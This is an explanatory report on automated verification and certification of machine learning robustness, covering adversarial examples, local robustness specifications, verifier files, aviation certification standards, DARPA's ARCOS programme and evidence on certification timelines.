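# Automated verification and certification of machine learning robustness

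## What a robustness claim is and what it means to certify one

A machine learning model is robust if its output stays acceptable when its input changes within stated limits. Certification is the decision by an authorised person or body that a system meets its requirements, and the certificate is the document that records the decision. Certifying a trained model for use in an aircraft, a car or a medical device involves robustness because cameras get dirty, sensors drift and people sometimes tamper with road signs. Before the model goes into service, someone has to judge from evidence whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Programs can help by searching for inputs that make a model fail and, for some models, by proving that no such input exists within the limits. Much of the careful writing about how far these programs help with certification comes from aviation, where the rules for software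 are strict and decades old.

### A classifier as a function

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the example of a handwritten 7 in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A network that reads digits turns these into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes the results through a simple function. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A training program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the predictions mostly match the labels.

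It is hard to tell what a neural network computes from its weights, even when the network is small. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it approximates the maximum on some inputs but not others. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but 0.07 for (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5. This error is hard to spot even with only ten numbers to inspect, and an image classifier can have millions.

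A person can still read a handwritten 7 if the image is slightly brighter or has a drop of ink in the corner. A neural network should be able to as well, but often it cannot. Vidot's 2022 thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, gives the standard illustration. A model correctly labels a photograph "cat", then labels it "dog" after someone adds computed noise too faint to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as small but intentionally worst-case. "Worst-case" matters because random noise of the same strength usually does much less harm than noise an attacker has worked out pixel by pixel.

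*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports results for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The paper concludes that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision, more than a decade after researchers first described the problem.

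### Turning "small changes" into a question for a program

Nobody can prove that a network recognises cats, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness can be specified without such a definition. It requires only that, for one image whose label is already known, the network keep that label when the image is changed slightly.

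Albarghouthi writes the requirement for the handwritten 7 as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The precondition is that each pixel of the input image lies within 0.1 of its value in the original. The postcondition is that the network predicts the same digit as it did for the original. Together they form a specification, a requirement precise enough for a program to check. The images that satisfy the precondition make up the perturbation set, and the distance 0.1 is usually written epsilon. A counterexample is a concrete input that violates the specification, such as an image in the set that the network classifies as a 1.

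Testing cannot cover every image in such a set. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or shift by the full 0.1, there would be 2 to the power 784 images to try, a number with 237 digits. The set also excludes the inky 7, because the drop of ink turns a few pixels from one extreme to nearly the other, a change far larger than 0.1. A network could therefore satisfy this specification and still misread that image, so somebody has to decide which disturbances the specification should cover.

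A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove the specification or to find a counterexample. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes the usual method, which is to search for a violation. The verifier combines the arithmetic of the network with the opposite of what the developer wants ("some image in the set gets a different label") and checks whether both can be true at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the specification holds. The verifier returns "unknown" if time runs out or the method is too coarse to decide.

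Two properties describe how far to trust a verifier's answer. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A sound verifier can still be useless if it answers "unknown" for every network. Many verifiers gain speed by replacing the network with a simplified version that allows every behaviour of the real network and some extra behaviour. A proof about the simplified version also holds for the real network, but an apparent failure may be a false alarm that the developer then has to investigate. For aviation, Vidot treats soundness as indispensable and completeness as desirable, but warns that a tool that raises too many false alarms is of no use.

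### Two things called "certified"

Researchers commonly call the result of such a proof "certified robustness" and the method a "certified defence". A more neutral name for the result is "robustness guarantee", meaning a mathematical or statistical statement about a model's behaviour on a perturbation set. This is very different from an aviation authority's decision to certify an aircraft to fly, and using "certified" for both has caused problems.

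Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "certified" can mislead the people who deploy these models. The guarantee establishes that the prediction stays constant near a given input, not that it is correct. A network that outputs "7" for every image is perfectly robust in this sense. A guarantee can also apply to an adversarial example. If an attacker has moved a cat photograph far enough into the region the network classifies as "dog", a verifier can correctly prove that every nearby image is also classified as "dog". A researcher in a laboratory knows the right label and would notice the error, but nobody has that label once the model is in service. The guarantee therefore cannot distinguish clean inputs from altered ones, and a user who takes "certified" at face value may skip other protections.

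*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends guarantees against small bounded changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and as a way to end the cycle of new attacks defeating each new defence. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, doubt even the minimal version. They point out that the neighbourhoods researchers choose are arbitrary and that no one can list in advance all the inputs around which the network ought to be stable, so it is unclear which safety claim the proof would support. The disagreement may arise because failure inside a tiny perturbation set is a good reason to reject a model, but success there is only a weak reason to accept one.

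A proof about a model, however wide-ranging, does not cover the whole system that uses the model. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much this can leave out. Its rules fill an enormous table, so researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 small neural networks, which became a common test case for verifiers. Most of the work checked single decisions, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead tested whether the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter, with the networks issuing a new instruction every second. Even with perfect sensors, immediate responses to each instruction and an intruder that only flies straight, their search usually took less than a minute to find near mid-air collisions. In one,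 the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and the networks steered it back in.

Even if someone proved the whole loop safe under those ideal conditions, an authority would still have to ask whether the conditions resemble real flying, what happens when the sensors fail, and how much remaining risk is tolerable. No theorem about a network can settle the last question, because it is a decision about what risk people will accept, and someone must be accountable for it.

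### Why the evidence for ordinary software does not carry over

Authorities have made such decisions about software for decades without proving much. In aviation they rely on DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Vidot explains that hardware reliability can be measured but software quality has no comparable metric, so the quality of the development process has to stand in for it. Engineers break the requirements for a system into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones close to the code, and then write the code. Every line must trace back to a requirement. Someone reviews it against that requirement, and tests derived from the requirements must exercise it. Each requirement must also trace forward to the code that implements it.

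The rigour required depends on what a failure could do. The five levels range from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. European rules for large aeroplanes require such catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

A reviewer checking an image classifier's source code against its requirements will find code that loads a file of weights, multiplies some matrices and sets negative numbers to zero. Every line may trace to a requirement, but the same code could be used to recognise runways or cats, because the classifier's behaviour comes from the weights. Khlaaf and Ryan write that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

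*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) argues that a reviewer cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, because there are often millions of weights, different subsets matter for different inputs, and the middle layers build representations that people cannot interpret. The weights also come from training data rather than from physics or a written requirement, so any trace would have to run through the data. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, which says that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". It also objects that a network may give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of language models that pick their words partly at random,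 but an ordinary image classifier with frozen weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. For such a classifier, the uncertainty is whether training produced the intended behaviour.

Vidot counts lost traceability as one of three gaps. Another is that the requirement is incomplete, since no text describes every appearance of a runway in every light and weather, and the training images have to fill in the rest. The third is unintended behaviour, such as extreme sensitivity to small disturbances, which training can introduce and the usual reviews and tests cannot rule out. A developer can still specify parts of the requirement. For a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, Vidot asks that the estimate increase when the aircraft is faster or heavier or the runway goes from dry to wet, which a verifier can check.

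Sometimes a complete specification exists. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work with simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS networks, for which a table already lists the right instruction at every point of a grid. They run the network on every grid point and store its mistakes in a small table, which the aircraft checks before using the network. The network alone is right on at least 97% of the data, and the combination matches the full table at every grid point. This avoids the specification problem because the answers existed before the network, which only compresses them. It does not establish whether the table's answers are good, and no such table exists for tasks like recognizing cats or runways.

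Some of the evidence used to certify conventional software still applies to machine learning, because the code around a network can have ordinary bugs. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial code analyser over YOLO, a widely used object detector, and found memory errors that could cause it to load wrong but plausible-looking weights. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that learned components can fit the conventional certification process up to level C, the middle of the scale, in selected applications such as reading runway signs. They write that the standard methods are insufficient above that level. The aviation standard for machine learning, AS6983, was still forthcoming in August 2026.

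### Who does what, and in what order

Several parties share the work of certification. The developer, called the applicant in aviation, builds the system and has to show that it complies. The tool maker supplies the verifiers and test programs, and may know nothing about the aircraft or car in question. If nobody independently checks a tool's output, someone must first show that the tool can be trusted without that check, which is called tool qualification. The assessor examines the evidence with some independence from the people who produced it. Under European product law, the assessor is sometimes an outside organisation called a notified body. Durand and colleagues also want independence within the developer's own company, where a separate team would hold a set of test data that the model's developers never see.

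The certification authority decides whether to certify an aircraft. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration, and in Europe it is EASA. Professional associations such as SAE, RTCA and EUROCAE write the technical standards. These have no legal force by themselves, so the authority agrees with each applicant which standards will count as a means of compliance. A verifier's results can inform any of these parties, but it cannot take on their responsibilities.

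The work roughly begins with someone writing the robustness requirement in a form that a program can check. Attack programs then look for counterexamples, since finding one early makes it unnecessary to attempt a proof. If they find none, a verifier tries to prove that none exist. Where the network is too big for that, random sampling can at least put a limit on how often it fails. The tools themselves then need checking, and so does the installed system, which may differ from the model that the verifier analysed. Language models and AI agents make nearly all of these steps harder. The resulting evidence goes into an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about the system, which people judge before anyone signs a certificate. When the model changes, much of this work has to be repeated. The work takes a lot of labour. Even for conventional software, Vidot puts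 the number of test scenarios for a highly critical system at up to tens of thousands.

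## Why automate the assessment of software evidence

Somebody has to read the results of all those tests. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, argued that people could not keep up with this work and started a programme called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) to automate much of it. Most of DARPA's reasons also apply to machine learning, though it did not single that field out.

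### DARPA's case

DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), which announced the programme, described certification as largely manual. Evaluators read through large numbers of documents and decide whether the software meets the criteria. A large system comes with more evidence than an expert can absorb, so the evaluation is shallow, incomplete or very slow.

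The verdict also depends on the evaluator. In *Automated Rapid Certification of Software*, a 2019 HCSS conference abstract, the programme's manager, Ray Richards, attributed this to differences in evaluators' expertise and bias, and to requirements that can be so vague that evaluators have to work out what the writer meant. For example, if a runway detector is required only to cope with bad weather, one evaluator may accept tests in rain while another wants fog and snow as well. DARPA does not seem to have published any measurement of how often evaluators disagree, so this part of the case rests on the agency's experience.

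Evaluators also have to reassess a component and its evidence in every system that uses it, DARPA complains on the programme's web page, *ARCOS*. If ten aircraft carry the same navigation module, evaluators assess it ten times. DARPA wanted them to assess it once and use the verdict as evidence in all ten. The long-term aim was something like an app store, where the military adds apps to a baseline platform to suit a mission, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (2019).

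Reusing an assessment is hard because a verdict on a component depends on the system around it. For example, checks of single decisions by the ACAS Xu networks missed near-collisions in whole encounters. To reuse an assessment safely, evaluators need to know its assumptions about the sensors, the speeds and the rest of the system, and whether the new system meets them. A program can do some of that comparison, but only if someone has written down the assumptions precisely.

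DARPA thought the time was right partly because the Pentagon wanted its contractors to replace documents with design models, which programs can read. Languages for writing machine-readable assurance cases also existed by then.

### How ARCOS divided the work

Some of the contractors built tools that generate evidence, which in ARCOS meant test results, simulations, mathematical analyses and quality records. GrammaTech, a software-analysis company, worked on writing, running and maintaining tests automatically. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) made evidence a by-product of designing new software. Its process starts with capturing and analysing the requirements, then breaks them down into architectural properties and a contract for each component, which states what the component may assume and what it must deliver. It ends with code that tools can analyse while it runs or without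 running it.

Evidence from many tools is hard to use until someone organises it, so GE Aerospace and the software firm Galois built RACK to do this. As Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal* explains, RACK pulls records from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems into a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. A test result might link to the requirement it tests, the version of the code that ran and the tool that ran it. A certifier could then search for every requirement that has no passing test on the current version.

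The links also help to record provenance: where evidence came from and what has happened to it since. In GE Aerospace's *GE Researchers Working to Speed Up Certification of Software* (2022), David Archer of Galois said that users should get a measure of confidence in each item, based on its origin, who handled it and when they modified it. Provenance matters a lot for a neural network because a robustness proof for last month's weights can look just like a proof for this month's.

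The remaining tools build the assurance case and help people judge how much confidence it deserves. *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (Castillo-Effen, 2024) gives a toy example of an automated check, using Lockheed Martin's CertGATE tools. The top claim, that a system is secure, rests on two smaller claims: that the system uses strong encryption, and that it has passed all its security tests. The second claim has test results attached, but the first has no evidence. One query checks whether every smaller claim has evidence and returns "false". Another returns the label of the unfinished claim. Automating these checks is useful because a gap that is easy to spot among two claims is hard to spot among several thousand.

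DARPA also planned to hire a separate contractor to measure progress, and barred that contractor from the rest of the programme, presumably so that nobody would evaluate their own tools. The test material was to get harder over four years, starting with a single software module, then several interacting modules, and finally a realistic military system. The plan still relied on human judgement, since the arguments had to convince a knowledgeable evaluator.

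### What came out of it

Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a public website that hosts tools, data and lessons from the ARCOS programme. The portal was still listed in 2026. Besides RACK, it offers CAID, which Vanderbilt's *CAID tool framework available* describes as a way to track dependencies between code, tests, documents and assurance cases. When someone changes the code, they can see which evidence the change might affect.

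Some of the work has reached industry. Traub, in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, describes ArcCert, a Lockheed Martin tool suite that began under DARPA. It collects evidence and builds the assurance case while developers are still writing the software, to avoid a rush of paperwork at the end. The company has tried it in pilot projects against the DO-178 aviation standard and a military airworthiness handbook. Users report spending less time and effort preparing for certification, but Traub, who works for Lockheed Martin, gives no figures.

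Nobody else seems to have published a count of the hours ARCOS tools saved, or a comparison of whether evaluators agreed more often or missed fewer faults when they used them. This is a little surprising because the programme had its own contractor for measurement, though the results may exist in unpublished reports. Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official who works on getting the agency's technology into use, told a conference that the approach was viable, Judson reported. Bishop was more interested in whether the whole defence department could adopt the tools, and whether people without PhDs could use them.

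A later programme may provide better numbers. In *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), DARPA announced projects that will apply its mathematical verification tools to operational military platforms, starting with the MQ-9 Reaper drone, and assess the cost, time and expertise the tools require. Each project lasts about 24 months, so full results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

### What machine learning adds

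A developer can retrain a model whenever new data arrives, and retraining can change every weight. A robustness proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed. After retraining, the developer has to run the verifier again or show that the old result still holds.

Recertification at the usual pace would struggle to keep up with a model that is retrained often. GE Aerospace estimated that recertifying a modest code change could take up to a year and cost up to $5 million. This estimate deserves some caution because the company gave no breakdown and had a $10.5 million ARCOS project to make recertification faster and less expensive. But if a learned component also took about a year to recertify, a team that retrained its model every three months would have about four newer versions by the time the first certificate arrived. Castillo-Effen uses the term "assurance rot", apparently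 for assurance cases that fall behind the systems they describe. He wants to re-evaluate the case continuously as the system and its mission change, but said in 2024 that this was not yet possible.

Scale is an even stronger reason to automate. Someone who looked at one image every second, day and night, would see about 32 million in a year, but the number of images in the handwritten 7's perturbation set has at least 237 digits. A verifier can check the whole set with one calculation if the network is small enough. For a robustness requirement, automation makes possible a check that people could not do by hand, whereas with ordinary documents it replaces reading they could do if they had the time.

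The evaluator no longer has to look at images, but still has plenty to do. They have to decide whether 0.1 was a sensible distance, whether they can trust the verifier, and what to do about the cases where it returned "unknown".

### Where the time goes

The argument from speed assumes that evaluation is the slow step. Some of the best data on this comes from European medical devices, where notified bodies assess many products before they can go on sale. The European Commission funds a regular survey of these bodies.

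The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which covers all 53 notified bodies with data up to February 2026, confirms that certification is slow. Of the 39 bodies that had issued certificates covering both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, 51% reported that the process takes 13 to 18 months from signed agreement to certificate, 31% reported 19 to 24 months, and 10% reported longer.

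In an earlier round, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025), 44 notified bodies estimated how certification time is divided. On average, they attributed 42% to their own document checks and 58% to manufacturers' revisions, though estimates of the notified body's share ranged from 10% to 70%. At the average split, an 18-month certification would still take about ten and a half months if a program did all the checking instantly. Halving the checking time would save just under four months.

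Much of the delay seems to start with the paperwork. In the 2026 round, only 14 of 52 bodies said that more than half of their submissions arrive complete. In the round with data up to December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute also found that manufacturers had asked 48 of 52 bodies to let them delay their technical files.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Notified bodies have an obvious reason to blame manufacturers for the delay, and only 17 of 53 have a monitoring system that can provide data on timelines, so many of the estimates are probably educated guesses. Aircraft and military software also may not follow the same pattern. DARPA says that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months. In that case, producing the evidence is the slow part, and tools that generate evidence could save more time than tools that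 assess it.

Supporters of automation can reply that a program also shortens the waiting. If it finds missing pages on the first day, the reviewer won't have to send the file back in month four. A company that sells such a program makes this argument in a press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026). It reports 21.2% less time per technical assessment, without giving a sample size or method, but only 5.8% more assessments per team. If review time were the only bottleneck, that reduction should let a team finish about 27% more files. The much smaller gain suggests that something else delayed the files, or that the reviewers used the saved time for other work.

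The law may also shorten the wait, with or without automated assessment. The press release and the consultancy I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* both report that Regulation (EU) 2026/977 sets maximum timelines for notified bodies. According to the release, these apply from February 2027, and the regulation limits how often a notified body can stop the clock to question a manufacturer. From 2028, each body will have to publish its median time from application to certificate. These figures should be more reliable than the present estimates.

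### Weak evidence, assessed quickly

Assessing evidence faster does not improve its quality. In Castillo-Effen's toy example, the query accepts the claim about security tests because a test report is attached, without checking whether the tests were any good. Similarly, an automated review of robustness results that looked only for completed proofs would take seconds to approve the network that answers "7" to every image.

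Some of the slowness is also useful. Bishop called the Pentagon's approval process very laborious, but added that its steps had led to better products in the past. Disagreement between evaluators can help by revealing that a requirement is vague. A program applies the same rule to every file, so if the rule is wrong, the same mistake goes into every certificate.

The people who build these tools mostly accept this and don't propose to leave the verdict to a program. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *CLARISSA* that their ARCOS project on assurance cases lets software check that the steps of an argument fit together. Human evaluators still have to attest that the evidence is strong enough, that the reasoning holds and that the remaining risks are negligible. Software is also good at catching some kinds of weak evidence, such as a missing test report or a proof that belongs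 to an older version of the model. The hope is that evaluators will spend less time looking for such gaps and more time asking whether the tests were worth running.

They might, or their employers might give them more files. A study could test this by planting faults in a set of evidence, giving it to evaluators with and without the tools, and counting how many faults each group finds.

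## Writing the robustness requirement so that a machine can check it

The value of a test or proof depends mostly on the requirement it checks. A verifier needs a formula with numbers in it, so it can't use a sentence like "the detector must work in bad weather". Whoever writes the formula has to decide what counts as bad weather, how bad it can get and what "work" means. These choices are easy to overlook later because the finished formula looks exact.

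### The local robustness formula

The most common formula describes what researchers call local robustness. Cullen and colleagues write it as

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε  ⟹  F(x) = F(x′)

Here x is a particular input, such as the image of the handwritten 7, stored as 784 numbers, and x′ is any altered version of it. F is the network together with the final step of picking the highest-scoring label, so F(x) is the label of the original and F(x′) is the label of the altered version. The double bars denote the distance between the two images, ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the requirement covers, and the arrow means "implies". The requirement is that every image within ε of the original gets the same label as the original.

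The small p sets how to measure the distance. If p is ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single number. If p is 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of the 7 becomes 0.1 brighter, the distance is 0.1 for p = ∞ but 2.8 for p = 2, so epsilon can't be interpreted without p. Mathematicians call these measures norms and the set of inputs within epsilon a norm ball, although for p = ∞ it has the shape of a box.

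The formula is local because it covers only the inputs near a single x. A global version would require any two inputs within epsilon of each other to get the same label, and no useful network can satisfy that. If someone turns a 7 into a 1 in steps smaller than epsilon, the label has to change at some step, and the images just before and after that step break the rule. Cullen and colleagues describe a relaxed version that lets the network decline to answer. Two nearby inputs may then get different results only if one result is a refusal.

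### The files that a verifier reads

A verifier needs two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a standard format that records the weights and the order of the calculations. The other contains the specification in VNN-LIB, a language for writing limits on a network's inputs and outputs. After a line with the version number, a VNN-LIB file for the handwritten 7 would look roughly like this:

```
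(declare-network digits
  (declare-input X float32 [1,784])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,10]))

; pixel 0 has the value 0.4 in the original
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.5))
; ... two such lines for each of the other 783 pixels

; some other digit scores at least as high as the 7
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,7])
            (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,7])
            ; ... likewise for 2 to 6, 8 and 9
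))
```

The last part describes the failure rather than the behaviour that the developer wants. This suits verifiers, which search for a violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the convention in the annual competition for verifiers.

The example uses version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, whose release Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025. Version 1.0 had no exact grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that the makers of verifiers supported incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, which rules out some ordinary requirements, such as Vidot's requirement that an estimate of braking distance increase with the aircraft's weight. Checking this means running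 the same network twice, with a lighter and a heavier aircraft, and comparing the results. Under version 1.0 the developer had to merge two copies into one new network, so the verifier analysed a different file from the one that would be used in flight. In version 2.0 the developer declares a second network, marks it as equal to the first, and writes the comparison directly.

Both versions keep the network in its own file so that a verifier can check the same network that goes into the product. The drawback is that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but had announced no release date by 2026. Version 2.0 works around this by listing what any model format must define and leaving each ONNX version to supply the definitions. It also requires users to state the number type. Writing "real" instead of the example's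 "float32" lets the verifier calculate with exact numbers, but the proof may not hold for a deployed network that rounds.

The new version was adopted quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, and four in the second track had specifications only in that version.

These files are still hard for people to check. Vehicle is a tool that generates them from a more readable language, and its manual page *Verifying a specification* describes them as low-level and often extremely large. One requirement may need many of them. The file for the handwritten 7 alone has 1,568 lines of pixel limits. Suppose the network expects pixel values from 0 to 255 and the author, thinking of a scale from 0 to 1, allows a change of 0.1. The file is valid, but the box is 255 times narrower than the author intended, and the verifier will probably return a quick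 proof that seems to confirm the intended requirement.

### Choosing the perturbation set

Norm balls are popular because a single number defines them and verifiers handle them well. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, and lets every number change by up to 1/255, the smallest change possible in an ordinary digital image.

Many real disturbances are far larger by this measure. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of robustness tests for robots, includes 42 of them, such as an obstacle that hides 72% of the target object and lighting at 0.64 times its normal strength. If pixel values fell in proportion to the light, a white pixel would drop by about 92/255. Geometry causes trouble too. When a picture moves one pixel sideways, every pixel takes its neighbour's value, which can be a huge change wherever there is an edge, though a person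 might not notice any difference. (Text needs other sets altogether, since no word is 1/255 away from another.)

Some physical faults fit into a box of allowed input values. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that imitate faults such as blur from a vibrating camera and lost pixels from a failing sensor. VNN-LIB limits each input value separately, so a specification can cover a dead pixel in a known place by letting that pixel take any value and holding the others fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so covering one dead pixel anywhere takes 1,024 specifications, and covering any two takes about 524,000.

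Blur is harder because all the pixels change together. A box wide enough to contain the blurred photograph also contains many images that aren't blurred versions of anything. One solution is to put a generative model in front of the classifier and give it a few extra inputs that control the disturbance. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which such a model slants handwritten digits. The perturbation set is every image the model produces from one digit while the control inputs stay within a small ball. In another benchmark, a model generates a road scene from five numbers: the distance to the car ahead and four settings for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly from the generated image.

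A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce. If its training images contained no snow, the perturbation set probably contains none either, and a reviewer could not tell this from the specification, which shows only limits on a few control numbers with no obvious meaning. The proof's relevance depends on how well the generated images match real ones, so someone has to compare the two.

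The effect of camera movement can be calculated from geometry, so it doesn't have to be learned from examples. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to work out how a picture changes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The competition's version simplifies the problem by taking the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches during the movement and letting all 5,376 numbers vary independently between those limits. A proof still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take.

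A camera on a working robot moves much more than that. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tests a robot with its camera displaced by up to 12 centimetres, 12,000 times as far, and by up to 12 degrees. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers shifts of up to a millimetre and turns of up to a degree along each axis, but its guarantee is statistical, based on randomly sampled camera positions. Proof is sometimes possible for changes of realistic size. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) reports guarantees for almost all test objects under rotations of up to 60 degrees either way. Its classifiers work on lists of points in space, which probably helps because a rotation moves each point by a simple formula and does not hide any points behind others.

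All these sets start from an example with a known label. Requirements for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks don't need one. The networks take only five inputs, which describe the state of the two aircraft in terms an engineer understands, so an engineer can write a requirement for a whole region of flight. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, lists the ten standard ACAS Xu properties in a table that gives the input limits and required output for each. One property limits the inputs to situations where an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the network violates it if it advises that no turn is necessary at any point within those limits. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

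These ten properties cover only part of the range in which the aircraft fly. The cersyve benchmark covers the whole of a bounded range, for control problems with two to six variables. Its specifications require that every state counted as safe meets the safety limits, and that the system always moves from one safe state to another. This is closer to what Bak and Tran examined when they simulated whole encounters. Checking it requires a description of how the system moves, which the benchmark's designers built into the network file, so the proof depends on that description as well. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, the description is a neural network that approximates the drone's motion. This approach does not work for cameras, because nobody can write down the range of pixel values that means "a runway in fog".

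### What a thousand proofs cover

Suppose a developer proves local robustness for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with p = ∞ and epsilon at 1/255. Each proof covers a box around one image, in which each of the image's 3,072 numbers can move up or down by 1/255. Each number ranges from 0 to 1, so the box covers 2/255 of that range, or about 0.8%. It therefore covers (2/255)³⁰⁷² of the input space, or about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸. The 1,000 boxes together cover about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁵, even if none overlap. Proving robustness for all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 would raise this to about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶³.

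The comparison is partly unfair because nearly all of that space is noise. An image made of 3,072 random numbers looks like television static. No working camera would produce one, so the label the network gives it hardly matters. Dividing by the set of images the camera might really produce would be fairer, but nobody can measure that set, for much the same reason that nobody can define a cat in pixels.

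But the boxes are also small compared with the differences between real photographs. If someone takes two photographs of a parked car a second apart, sensor noise will probably change at least one of the 3,072 numbers by more than 1/255, which puts the second photograph outside the box around the first. Nearly every image that the network receives in service will therefore lie outside all 1,000 boxes, where no proof applies. The developer can argue that a network that is robust around 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen images is probably robust around most others of the same kind. This statistical argument is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf and Ryan's objection, because it doesn't support any conclusion about kinds of image that nobody thought to collect.

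### Does a guarantee make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that so far it doesn't. An adversarial example can also have a guarantee, so they conclude that users can reliably act only on a missing guarantee.

An attacker might not keep to the norm that the defender chose. For example, a guarantee for p = 2 with a radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers an even change to all 3,072 numbers only up to 0.5/√3072 per number, which is about 2.3/255. A change of 3/255 to every number is still very hard to see, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee is also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture.

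A guarantee can even help attackers, because those who know the radius can skip searching inside it and start further out. The paper therefore recommends showing guarantees only to people with trusted access to the model. Finally, it warns that users may drop their other protections, which it calls security theatre. This is a prediction about how people behave, and the paper calls for research on it.

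Cullen and colleagues consider two replies, that partial protection is better than none and that today's tools are only for experts who know the limits. They answer that false confidence can cancel out the benefit, and that experts' results reach people who aren't experts. A better reply is that an assessor can use the proofs to work out how far an attack could lower accuracy. The developer can count the labelled test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under any change up to a size epsilon. For one CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% by this stricter count, at an epsilon of 2/255. If the images in service resemble the test images, an attacker who stays within 2/255 can't push accuracy much below 66%, whatever method they use. Adversarial examples with guarantees of their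 own don't weaken this result, because the count starts from clean images. The proofs also help attackers less if they already have the model's weights, since they could then work out the radius themselves.

This reply works only for attackers who stay within epsilon, and the paper agrees that a guarantee holds against them. But attackers don't have to stay within it. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put a sticker on it, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The 66% is therefore good evidence about one stated disturbance, but it is evidence about security only if someone can explain why an attacker is limited to that disturbance.

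### What people have to decide

That explanation has to come from people who know where the system will operate, because a verifier cannot work it out from the network file. They know, for example, whether the camera sits behind a windscreen that gets dirty, and who could reach the camera or the signs in its view.

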